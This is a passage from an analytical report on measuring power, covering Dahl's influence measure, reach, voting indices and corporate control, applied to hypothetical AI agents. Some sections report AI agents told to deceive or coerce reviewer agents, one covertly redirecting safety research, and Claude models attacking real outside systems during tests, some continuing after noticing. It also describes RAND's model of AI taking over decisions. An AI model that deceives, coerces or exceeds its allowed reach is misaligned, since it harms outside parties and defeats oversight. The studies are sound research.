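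This baseline is hard to estimate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that the employer might have found nobody else at the same salary, and that the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up. The runner-up is also free to do good elsewhere, so a full estimate has to account for a chain of people moving between jobs.

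A replaceable agent can still have a lot of power. If the Operator halts payments and the next-best operator would have continued them, M is close to 1. An agent looks weak compared with its replacement only when it does what the replacement would have done.

Another possible baseline is what people expect the agent to do. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline for robots and vehicles that share space with people. It calculates how many of a pedestrian's safe movements a robot removes, compared with the number left if the robot had made its normally expected move. A robot that cuts across the pedestrian's path gets a positive score, while one that makes the expected move scores zero by definition. This is a sensible way to assess the robot's driving, but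 it would be a bad way to measure the power of a border guard who turns back every traveller, because the guard would score zero for doing what everyone expects.

### Many AI systems that behave alike

If the next-best agent is almost identical, each agent looks weak even when the group has great influence. Suppose that without the Adviser, officials would consult a rival system and take the same measures 89% of the time instead of 90%. The Adviser's M falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The rival's M is just as small, because officials could turn to the Adviser instead. But if both disappeared, the rate would drop to 70%. To find the influence of the whole group, an analyst has to remove or change all its members at once.

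There is good evidence that AI systems are often close substitutes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

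Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the models. Still, a rejected applicant would often gain little if one employer switched to a different model, even though the models together largely determine who gets an interview.

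Whether such a class has power, or only a large combined effect, depends partly on whether its members can act together. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city, without letting them communicate with a partner. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When differing answers earned a reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

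The results suggest that copies of a model can coordinate without exchanging messages, and that they struggle to behave differently even when they have a reason to. Naming the same city requires much less coordination than pursuing a common policy, but it would still be unwise to treat a million copies as a million independent agents with negligible influence each.

### Measuring influence between AI agents

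*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) measured something close to M for AI agents that try to sway one another. The researchers built five test environments. In three of them, one agent asks another to approve a product feature, some software or a scientific report, and every request has a flaw that should lead the reviewer to reject it. In some runs, the researchers told the requesting agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion (threatening or imposing negative consequences). In baseline runs, they told it to present the request and accept the decision.

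The researchers tested six models as requesters and three as reviewers, with 100 runs for each pair of models in each scenario and condition. Together with a fourth environment, in which two assistants negotiate a meeting time, these runs produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts. The table shows how many percentage points approval rates rose above the baseline across the three review environments.

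| Method | All runs where researchers asked for it | Runs where the agent used it as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

In Dahl's terms, an instruction to deceive had an M of about 0.31. The two columns differ most for coercion, largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. The figures for all runs therefore reflect willingness as well as ability. The other column is a closer measure of ability, but its runs are not a random sample. A further analysis by Smith and colleagues suggests it overstates the effect of coercion.

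The baseline is also imperfect because its runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas an agent instructed to influence the reviewer could keep trying after a rejection. Some of the increase must come from giving the reviewer more chances to say yes. The labels are inexact too, since 57% of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, even though the instructions forbade making things up.

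In the negotiations, measured influence depends heavily on the choice of response. Agents instructed to persuade got their preferred meeting time in 36% of runs, up from 3%, which is an M of about 0.34. But 35% of their runs ended with no meeting. Persuasion made almost no difference to the average score when the preferred time earned full marks, an acceptable compromise half marks and a failed negotiation nothing. Deception got the preferred time in 70% of runs and led to far fewer failures.

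In the fifth environment, two agents worked on AI safety research together, and one secretly aimed to redirect the other. Persuasion made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. The effect varied widely between pairs of models, so a model's M depends on its partner. Smith and colleagues tested only pairs, so their results don't show how influence spreads when hundreds of agents work together.

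### Scoring the three agents

The Operator has an M close to 1, but only on whether payments stop. Its baseline here is the system running as usual.

The Adviser's M is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on each of a very large number of decisions. Dahl used the same figure to illustrate Lyndon Johnson's influence, as Senate majority leader, over Democratic senators on federal aid to education. For every 1,000 measures that the Adviser recommends, officials take about 200 more than they otherwise would. This assumes that they would have taken 70% of those same measures without the recommendation. If the 70% comes from less popular measures, and the Adviser tends to recommend what officials already favour, then it is partly a chameleon and its M is below 0.2.

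An M of 0.2 may understate how persuasive the Adviser is, because officials would have taken most of the measures anyway. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's formula for causal power, one of several compared in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), corrects for this by dividing M by 1 − p₂, which gives the Adviser 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If it were equally persuasive about a measure that officials would otherwise take only 10% of the time, it would raise the rate to 70%, and M would be 0.6. M better reflects how much the Adviser changes policy now, while Cheng's formula better indicates what it could do if it began to recommend unpopular measures.

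The Investor, which came first on resource share, has an M of about zero on company votes because its stakes carry no voting rights. It could still have influence through anticipated reactions, since managers might avoid decisions that could lead it to sell, even if they never hear from it. To find out, an analyst would have to ask what those managers would do if the Investor wanted something different.

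## Reach: how many people and how many kinds of decision

M covers one response at a time. To judge how close an agent's power is to global, an analyst also needs to know how many people the agent can affect (population reach) and in how many kinds of decision (issue range). An agent's reach combines the two.

Counting the people and kinds of decision within an agent's reach requires judgments about whether one person should count for as much as another and what makes two decisions different in kind.

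### Comparing issue ranges

Dahl describes two ways to decide which of two agents has the wider issue range. Under the stricter one, inclusion, A's range is wider than B's if A can affect everything B can and at least one thing more. This requires no judgment about which decisions matter, but it often gives no answer. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and to brush his teeth before bed, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed every morning. Neither father's range includes the other's, so inclusion can't rank them.

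The looser method treats a broad category of responses as comparable and counts them. Dahl's two responses, bathing and brushing teeth, then outnumber his neighbour's one, breakfast in bed. Many parents would dispute this result, since it is hard to get a child to serve breakfast in bed. The count also depends on wording, because bathing and brushing teeth become a single response if we call them "getting ready for bed". Dahl thought it fruitless to look for one scale for every purpose, and left researchers to choose a definition that fits their question.

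Counting people has the same difficulty. If Dahl could get 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education, nobody would think this equal to getting 49 senators to support it. The students' support would barely help predict whether a bill will pass, though it might be more useful than the senators' support for predicting the size of a campus demonstration.

### Ten students and the New Haven police

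Even if we could count both people and decisions, we would still need to combine the counts with M, and an example from Dahl shows why this is difficult. He can get each of ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to 1, when they would rather leave for New York. The New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl asks who has more power, and concludes that there is no answer unless we are ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

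One way to compare the agents is to multiply the number of people by M, which gives the number of responses each agent changes. Dahl changes about ten. If 60 students park near his office and all of them would otherwise overstay, the police change 30. But this method gives moving a car the same weight as giving up a Friday afternoon. If the afternoon counts four times as much, Dahl has the higher total, 40 to 30, and if it counts three times as much, they tie. The definition of power doesn't specify which weight to use.

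Multiplication works well when the responses are similar. It would be a reasonable way to compare the New Haven police with another city's police if both enforced the same parking rules. Comparing two agents requires no rate if they can affect the same people in the same kinds of decision, because the one with the higher M has more power.

### Power on tax and power on foreign policy

Counting kinds of decision would matter less if power in one domain were good evidence of power in others. Some early research on cities seemed to assume that it was. In one study of a large Southern city, the researcher gave local leaders a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project that needed wide support. The answers suggested a pyramid, with a few people at the top making the key decisions. Dahl objected that the question didn't distinguish taxes from schools or from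 attracting new industry. The same answers could come from a city where one small group runs everything or from one with different leaders for each subject.

Dahl, James March and David Nasatir checked for this in the US Senate. They took the 34 senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 and used their recorded votes to rank them once on foreign policy and once on tax and economic policy.

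They compared senators in pairs. For George and Knowland, they calculated how often the Senate passed a measure in each of four situations: both in favour, both against, only George in favour, and only Knowland in favour. George's influence is the change in the probability of passage when he switches sides and Knowland does not. Knowland's is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped. When both senators' influence is positive, their ranking depends only on the votes on which they disagreed. If the Senate passed 70% of the measures that only George favoured and 40% of those that only Knowland favoured, George would rank higher.

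The researchers then sorted the senators into three bands on each subject. The table shows how many fell into each combination.

| | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on tax | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium on tax | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low on tax | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Eleven senators were in the top band on foreign policy and twelve on tax, but only George, Hoey and Maybank were in both. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect about four to be in both. Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but was in the bottom band on tax, while Millikin came second on tax but was in the bottom band on foreign policy. There are too few senators to conclude that power on one subject goes with weakness on the other, but there is no sign in the table that power on one carries over to the other.

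Committee work seems to explain part of the pattern. Six of the 34 had served at least five years on the Foreign Relations Committee, and four of them were in the top band on foreign policy. Six had served that long on the Finance Committee, and five of them were in the top band on tax. Only George had served at least five years on both.

The rankings have serious weaknesses. The researchers compared only 158 of the 561 possible pairs on foreign policy and 206 on tax. They also could not screen out satellites, and Dahl imagines that Hoey might have been one of George's. He had no evidence of this, but if it were true, the top band on both subjects would contain only two influential senators. A senator with opinions near the middle of the Senate would also have ranked high without persuading anyone. The lack of overlap might then show only that different senators held middling opinions on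 different subjects. Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, reviewed Dahl's concept and emphasised how hard it is to define power in a measurable way.

In *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, Volden and Wiseman (2025) scored members of Congress in 21 issue areas for 2023–25. The scores are based on the bills each member sponsored, not on how the member voted, and combine fifteen measures of how many bills there were, how far they got and how substantial they were. Twenty-eight senators filled the 42 top places, one for each party in each area, and 22 of them led their party in only one area. Many of the leaders chaired a committee that covered their area.

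The exceptions included Gary Peters, who led the Democrats in seven areas, from immigration to transportation, and John Cornyn, who led the Republicans in five although his party was in the minority. These scores also have no baseline, so they measure activity and success, not M. Because the average score in every area is 1, a member can score very high where few others are trying. One House Republican, for example, has 191.9 of the 448 points available on civil rights.

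Together, the two studies suggest that we shouldn't infer general power from power in one domain, at least among legislators. Legislators' limited time may be part of the reason. Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Foxes vs. Hedgehogs*, found that the most effective members of Congress typically devoted about half of their bills to a single area, which gave them expertise without tying them to one subject. An AI system that can run many copies of itself may not face the same trade-off between breadth and expertise, so the pattern among senators might not apply to it.

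### How far people will comply

Wrong's *Power* takes three attributes of power from the political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel. Extensiveness is the number of people who comply, and comprehensiveness is the variety of things that the powerful party can get them to do. These two are close to population reach and issue range. Intensity is how far the powerful party can push its demands before people stop complying.

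Intensity is different from M, which describes a single demand. Suppose a tax office and the leader of a small sect each ask for 10% of people's income. Nearly everyone pays, and they would have paid nothing without the demand, so M is close to 1 in both cases. If they ask for 90%, the tax office will face mass evasion, while the sect's members may still pay. To measure intensity, an analyst would have to calculate M for increasingly large demands and find where it drops sharply.

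A count of people and decisions leaves out the intensity of power. The village tyrant from the start of this report has power that is comprehensive and intense but not extensive. A company that controls every lift in the world has power that is extensive but neither comprehensive nor intense. One agent probably won't often have all three to a high degree, because controlling people closely usually requires supervisors, who must themselves be controlled. Cheap automated surveillance could weaken this limit by reducing the need for supervisors.

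### Four domains, or seven

To count domains, an analyst needs a list of them. The best-known candidate is the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of social power, which the University of Sussex's *6 Sources of power* summarises. Ideological power comes from organising knowledge and meaning, as churches do. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature. Military power is the mobilisation of violence. Political power comes from the state's regulation of a territory.

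Domhoff (2012) accepts that people have created organisations for a vast array of purposes, but argues that only four kinds, economic, political, military and religious, generate much power over society as a whole. Bar-Yam (2018), in *Power and leadership*, tries to derive the four from people's motives for handing decisions over to others. Both are reasonable defences of the list as a way to write history. But Mann, as quoted by Who Rules America, describes the four as overlapping networks of social interaction and denies that they are dimensions or levels of a single whole, which is a reason not to treat them as a checklist of separate items.

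A different list can also change which agent ranks first, which is a bigger problem. Suppose one agent has great influence over a country's news, schools and religious life, and another has great influence over its army and economy. On Mann's list, the first agent reaches one domain and the second reaches two. Splitting the ideological domain into news, schools, religion and entertainment makes seven domains in all. The first agent then reaches three and the second still reaches two, even though neither agent's influence has changed.

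Real classifications vary in the same way. Volden and Wiseman sorted bills into 19 areas in their 2020 paper and 21 in their 2025 scores. In the earlier paper, they measured specialisation by the share of a member's bills in that member's most common area. Henry Waxman was an extreme specialist by this measure, because nearly three quarters of his bills were on health while he chaired the House health subcommittee. If they had divided health into hospitals, drugs, insurance and nutrition, he would have looked more like a generalist.

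Comparing agents by inclusion avoids this weakness. If A can affect every decision that B can, A reaches at least as many domains as B on any list. A finer list may turn a tie into a lead for A but can never put B ahead. But neither imaginary agent's range includes the other's, which is why the choice of list matters so much for them.

### Weighting domains by what depends on them

An analyst could weight each domain by how much else depends on it. Suppose that losing electricity would halt 90% of a country's other activity, losing payments would halt 60% and losing film production would halt 1%. Dividing each figure by their sum gives weights of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.01. An agent that controls electricity then scores 0.60, while one that controls both payments and film scores about 0.40. This is a clear improvement on simply counting domains, which puts the second agent ahead by two to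 one.

However, the weights still depend on how finely we divide the domains. Suppose we split electricity into generation and transmission. Losing either would halt 90% of other activity, so the four figures become 90, 90, 60 and 1, and the weights about 0.37, 0.37, 0.25 and less than 0.01. The score of an agent that controls the whole electricity system rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although the agent has gained no new ability. An agent that controls only transmission scores half as much, even though it can cause the same nationwide blackout.

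A better method is to ask how much would halt if everything the agent controls failed at once. The answer is 90% for both the agent with the whole system and the one with transmission alone, regardless of where one draws the line between generation and transmission. But this is a counterfactual measure rather than a count of domains, so it needs a baseline. The result also depends on how long the failure lasts, since a hospital with a generator can cope with an hour's blackout much better than with a month's.

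This measure also counts the ability to stop things, which may not come with the ability to direct them. The electricity company could close every operating theatre in the country but has no say in which patients the surgeons treat. An agent with moderate influence over the health ministry might have much more say in that, yet would score close to zero.

Fixed weights would conflict with Mann's view too. According to Who Rules America, he thinks any kind of power can turn into any other, and none of the four kinds is ultimately primary. Money can buy political influence, and armies can overthrow governments. Weights could still work for one country in one decade, but Mann's view suggests they will go out of date.

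### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite measure for tracking how AI shifts power between groups. It starts with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government) and considers the power of each over each of the others. That makes twelve relationships, since the technology sector's power over government is counted separately from government's power over the technology sector.

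The index would describe each relationship along six dimensions, mostly from Dahl:

- the resources that the first group can draw on
- the means by which it uses them
- the kinds of behaviour in the second group that it can affect
- how much it changes the probability of each
- what exerting influence costs the first group
- what complying costs the second group

Population reach has no entry of its own. It comes in through the number of other groups that a group has power over.

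Kim and colleagues leave the indicators, the data sources and the final design to a panel of experts, who would answer several rounds of questions. After each round, the organisers would summarise the answers and the experts could revise their own, until the answers stopped changing much. The published index would contain a profile of each group, a set of numbers for each relationship and a written report explaining them.

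This avoids Dahl's objection as long as the dimensions stay separate. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be comparable, and consider it futile to seek a single number for a company's total power. But they also allow combining the relationships into an overall profile, and anyone who does so has to choose weights. A panel can choose them openly and apply them consistently, which is useful for tracking changes over time. However, agreement among experts does not show that what they weigh has a common unit, just as a vote could not settle whether Dahl or the New Haven police had more power. Dahl would probably have accepted the panel's weights for a specific purpose but rejected them as a measure of power in general.

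Another problem is that the result depends partly on how the researchers define the groups, as it does with domains. Civil society includes almost everybody, yet it counts as one group out of four. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index might divide the technology sector into ten actors. The number of relationships would then rise from 12 to 156, and a government's population reach would appear to grow because it had power over more actors.

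The index also covers people and organisations, not AI systems, so the Operator and the Adviser would appear in it only as part of whichever company built them. It includes only power-over that somebody exercises, so it would miss a group that was waiting to use its power.

### Granted reach and actual reach

The people and decisions an agent can affect in practice can differ from those it is supposed to be able to affect. For example, a regulator may have legal authority over every bank in a country but too few inspectors to visit more than a handful, so its actual reach is narrower than its legal reach.

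With AI systems, the more worrying error is to underestimate reach. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Their granted reach covered only a practice exercise, but a set-up mistake had left the internet open, so they could affect companies that had no part in the exercise. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed a harmful software package that a model had uploaded to a public repository.

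A measure based on instructions would have put the models' population reach at zero. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which suggests that connections are a better guide to actual reach than permissions. But connections set only an upper limit on reach, because an agent may not use all of them. One of the models stopped its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

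### Scoring the three agents

An agent's score for population reach depends on whether we count only the people it affects directly or also those it affects through others. For example, suppose the Adviser advises 50 senior officials in each of its 100 countries.

| Agent | People it affects directly | People it affects through others | Mann's domains it affects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Those it trades with | Savers and employees in many countries | 1 (economic) |
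| Operator | 400 million | Anyone who relies on payments from those 400 million | 1 (economic) |
| Adviser | 5,000 | Most residents of 100 countries | 1 (political) |

The Operator directly affects by far the most people, 80,000 times as many as the Adviser. If we include effects through others, the Adviser probably affects the most, because governments make decisions for everyone in their territory. The Investor is the hardest to score, because selling its 8% of the world's financial assets could affect the savings of a great many people, but most of them only slightly.

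All three reach one domain on Mann's list, but a finer list separates them. The Adviser's officials deal with agriculture, defence, education and most of the other areas on Volden and Wiseman's list of 21, so the Adviser might reach all of them, while the Operator would still reach only one or two. Counting effects through others would also raise the Adviser's score on Mann's list to four, since governments run armies, tax businesses and decide what schools teach. The Operator could also disrupt all four domains, because soldiers, shopkeepers, civil servants and priests need to be paid, but it couldn't tell any of them what to do.

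No agent's issue range includes another's. The Adviser's comes closest, because the Adviser could recommend that officials order the Operator to halt payments. At the Adviser's usual M, that recommendation would raise the probability of such an order by 20 percentage points, whereas the Operator could halt payments without asking anyone.

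## Being decisive: votes, shares and coalitions

The Operator can act alone, but boards, committees and parliaments make many of the largest decisions, and their members need one another's votes. A member is decisive when changing their vote would change the result. How often a member is decisive can differ greatly from their share of the votes.

### Pivots and swings

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik devised the best-known index of voting power in 1954. If the members of a group join the supporters of a motion one at a time, the pivot is the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota, the number of votes needed to win. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is the pivot.

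In an example Riker uses, A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 of a group's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The three can join a coalition in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, **99**, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, **51**, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, **99**, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, **100** | A |
| C, A, B | 1, **51**, 100 | A |
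| C, B, A | 1, 50, **100** | A |

A is the pivot in four of the six orders, so A's index is 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. C has only one vote and B has 49, but they have equal power because each can help form a majority only by joining A. Together they have 50 votes, one too few to win without A. If A bought a single vote from B, A would be the pivot in every order and its index would rise from 2/3 to 1.

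A member's Banzhaf index is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members that change from losing to winning when that member is added, regardless of the order of joining. Each such change is called a swing. The four combinations for A are nobody, B alone, C alone, and B and C together. A makes the difference in the last three, so A's index is 3/4. B makes a difference only when A is in and C is out, and C only when A is in and B is out, so each scores 1/4. Analysts often divide these scores by their sum, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

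Before that division, the Banzhaf index equals Dahl's M in the special case where the alternative to voting yes is voting no and everyone else votes by tossing a coin. If A votes yes, the motion passes unless B and C both vote no, which has probability 1/4. If A votes no, the motion can't pass. A's M is therefore 3/4 − 0 = 3/4.

Riker also tries a count that credits everyone in the coalition at the moment it wins, not only the pivot, and gets 3/7 for A and 2/7 each for B and C. A's share of the power is 67%, 60% or 43%, depending on the index, although the votes and the quota are the same. All three methods give B and C equal shares. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure power in networks, lists such disagreements among the main difficulties with these indices.

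### Does AI gain what people lose?

Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to one because every order has exactly one pivot, so if one member loses power, the others must gain it. Under Dahl's definition, total power can fall to zero. The three people in Riker's example, who can influence an outcome but not each other, each have an M of zero but a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3.

Riker traces the contrast to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is a recipe, something a person can do to make the effect happen, so nobody has power if nobody has a recipe. In the second, a cause is the full set of conditions that produce an outcome. Every outcome has such a set, so somebody always has a share in producing it. Riker wanted definitions of power to move towards the second idea, but admitted that the Shapley–Shubik index works only for situations that resemble a committee.

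The choice matters for the common claim that AI systems gain whatever power people lose. Suppose a committee of three people decides by majority, and two AI systems then join with one vote each.

| Measure | People's total before | People's total after | AI systems' total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Banzhaf, before dividing by the sum | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 |

On the Shapley–Shubik index, the AI systems gain exactly as much as the people lose. This would be true of any new members, so it isn't evidence about AI. On the undivided Banzhaf index, the AI systems gain twice as much as the people lose.

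People can also lose this kind of power without anybody gaining it. If the original three voters switched from majority rule to unanimity, each person's Banzhaf index would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, because a yes vote would change the outcome only when the other two also voted yes. Their Shapley–Shubik scores would stay at 1/3. An index with a fixed total is a reasonable way to measure who decides, but it can't show that everyone has become less able to get things done.

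### Owning a company and controlling it

A shareholder with 51% of a company's votes usually controls all of it, and that control can extend through a chain of companies. Suppose a family owns 60% of a company with $10 billion in revenue, which owns 60% of another with $20 billion. The family's share of the revenue is 0.6 × 10 + 0.36 × 20, or $13.2 billion. But the family can outvote everyone else in the first company and, through that company, in the second, so it controls all $30 billion in revenue.

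*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) made this calculation for 43,060 transnational companies, using ownership data from 2007. With their owners and subsidiaries, these formed a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders. 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over the companies' revenue, whereas the top 4.35% were needed to account for 80% of the revenue itself. The highest-ranked shareholders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest.

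A group of 147 companies, most of them financial, held nearly 40% of the control. They also almost fully controlled themselves, because companies in the densely connected core of the network owned about three quarters of one another's shares. The results changed little when Vitali and colleagues used rules that left minority shareholders some control. However, they knew of no study showing that this core had ever acted as a bloc. Without such coordination, the 40% adds up the control of many separate agents and doesn't measure the power of any one of them.

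Abeltino and colleagues object that the method's fixed threshold treats a shareholder just below it as having no influence. They also explain that simple versions of the calculation count the same control repeatedly when companies own shares in each other. Vitali and colleagues corrected for these ownership loops, but their measure still counts the same subsidiary as controlled by both a company and that company's owner.

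Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020) extended the Shapley–Shubik index to chains of ownership in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*. In one of their examples, B owns 40% of company A, while C and D own 30% each. C and an investor, E, each own half of D, so each has a 1/2 chance of controlling it. If C controls D, C commands 60% of A and controls it. If E controls D, then B, C and E each have a 1/3 chance of controlling A. C's power over A is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, while B's is 1/6, even though B is the largest direct shareholder.

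Mizuno and colleagues applied the method to 49 million companies. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, ranked first when they counted only direct shareholdings but 31,340th when they traced control back to BlackRock's own shareholders. Governments rose in the second ranking, with China's in first place and seven in the top twenty.

Mizuno and colleagues stress that these rankings describe what the chain of ownership would permit. The rankings can mislead about who decides. Vanguard, another asset manager, also fell far down the list because its own index funds are among its largest shareholders. The calculation assigns Vanguard's power to those funds, although Vanguard manages them.

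### One share with half the votes

The share structure in Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public separates ownership from control much more directly. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to profits. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which earn the same returns as Class A but almost never carry a vote.

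The Class F share is the pivot in every possible order, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market would still have an index of zero. This changes if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share. Its votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome.

A single Class T share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the share, elect a majority of the directors. One vacancy can remove that majority, though. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats shortly before the filing. Four were the trust's to fill, but one of those was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's directors could outvote the other three on a full board, but with the vacancy, a vote along those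 lines would be tied at three each, and the chief executive, whom ordinary shareholders had elected to the board, would decide it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them.

### RAND's model of agency erosion

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) uses decisiveness to track how much say people have as AI systems take on more decisions. The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective choice. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision whatever everyone else does. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

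Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table shows the last two for an invented committee that decides by majority.

| Members | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Only people | Mixed | Only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
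| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Going from five people to three is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision. The minimal coalitions shrink but remain entirely human. Giving AI systems two of the five seats is AI enfranchisement. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes. Replacing a third person has a much larger effect than replacing the first two, because the AI systems can then decide everything without human votes.

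The remaining pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people deciding. If an AI system passed on only three of twenty options to a committee of five, the first row of the table would still describe the committee. No group of members could choose any of the seventeen options they never saw, but an analyst would notice this only by examining all twenty.

According to Moon and Boudreaux, the erosion has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every winning group must then contain all of that coalition's members, and nobody outside it can affect anything. This is a useful warning sign, but it isn't always bad. In a village that decides everything by unanimous consent, the single minimal coalition is the whole village. Three generals who rule together would meet the definition without any AI. We therefore can't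 infer much about human agency from the end state until we know who is in the coalition.

The mathematics also doesn't show that people's loss of power would be irreversible. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might be. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions would be costly. All three seem plausible, but they are predictions about institutions and would have to be tested separately.

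### Finding the coalitions in practice

Written rules can show who has a vote, but not whether anybody uses it. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. But an official who accepts 99% of recommendations may be approving them unread, or may be checking the work of a very good system. Planting a few bad recommendations and counting how many the official rejects would help distinguish the two.

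Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, counted minimal coalitions for AI coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out which combinations of people and AI systems could bring about each one. In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks for approval, the AI assistant and its user could achieve 597 of the outcomes, and 279 of those required both of them. In "Full Access" mode, the assistant could achieve all 599 alone. Switching modes added only two outcomes to what the assistant and user could achieve between them, but it raised the share the assistant could achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

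Chen and colleagues also give each participant a score, averaged over all 599 outcomes. A participant gets 1 for an outcome they can achieve alone, 1/2 if they need one partner, 1/3 if they need two, and so on. With approval required, the assistant scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.76, and the user scores 0.23. The scores don't have to add up to one, so one participant's gain need not be another's loss. If a second assistant could do everything the first could, it would get the same score as the first, whose score wouldn't change.

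Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring that the decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones, include people. Counts like these could show whether a system meets that requirement, but not whether the people involved were paying attention, because a user who approves every request without reading it counts as much as one who reads them all.

### Fixed rules, fixed questions and independent votes

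All these indices take the decision rule as given, so they don't measure the power to change it. Abeltino and colleagues note that the classical ones were designed for single, isolated votes. Anthropic's Class F share has an index of 1 today, but it will disappear if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. A Codex user in Full Access mode has no part in any of the 599 outcomes, but may be able to switch the mode back.

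The indices also assume a fixed question, although whoever chooses the question may have a great deal of power without casting a vote.

These measures also treat members' votes as independent, or at least every order of joining a coalition as equally likely. Suppose that A and B, with 50 and 49 votes, are enemies who always vote on opposite sides. C's single vote then decides the result whenever A is in favour, and B's 49 votes never make a difference. If C instead always copied A, A would in effect have the 51 votes needed for complete control.

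AI could make votes much less independent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few AI models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. In a parliament of 101 members, for example, 30 might always vote as the same model advises. The usual method would still give each member an index of 1/101 and the model none.

The result is very different if the 30 members vote as a single bloc. The bloc is the pivot if between 21 and 50 of the other 71 members join before it. That is 30 of the 72 equally likely positions, so its Shapley–Shubik index is about 0.42, which is higher than its 30% share of the votes. Its undivided Banzhaf index is above 0.999, because the index treats the other 71 votes as coin tosses, which hardly ever produce a margin large enough to defeat 30 votes cast together. Legislators belong to parties and don't vote independently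 at random, so the Banzhaf figure is probably far too high for most parliaments.

### Scoring the three agents

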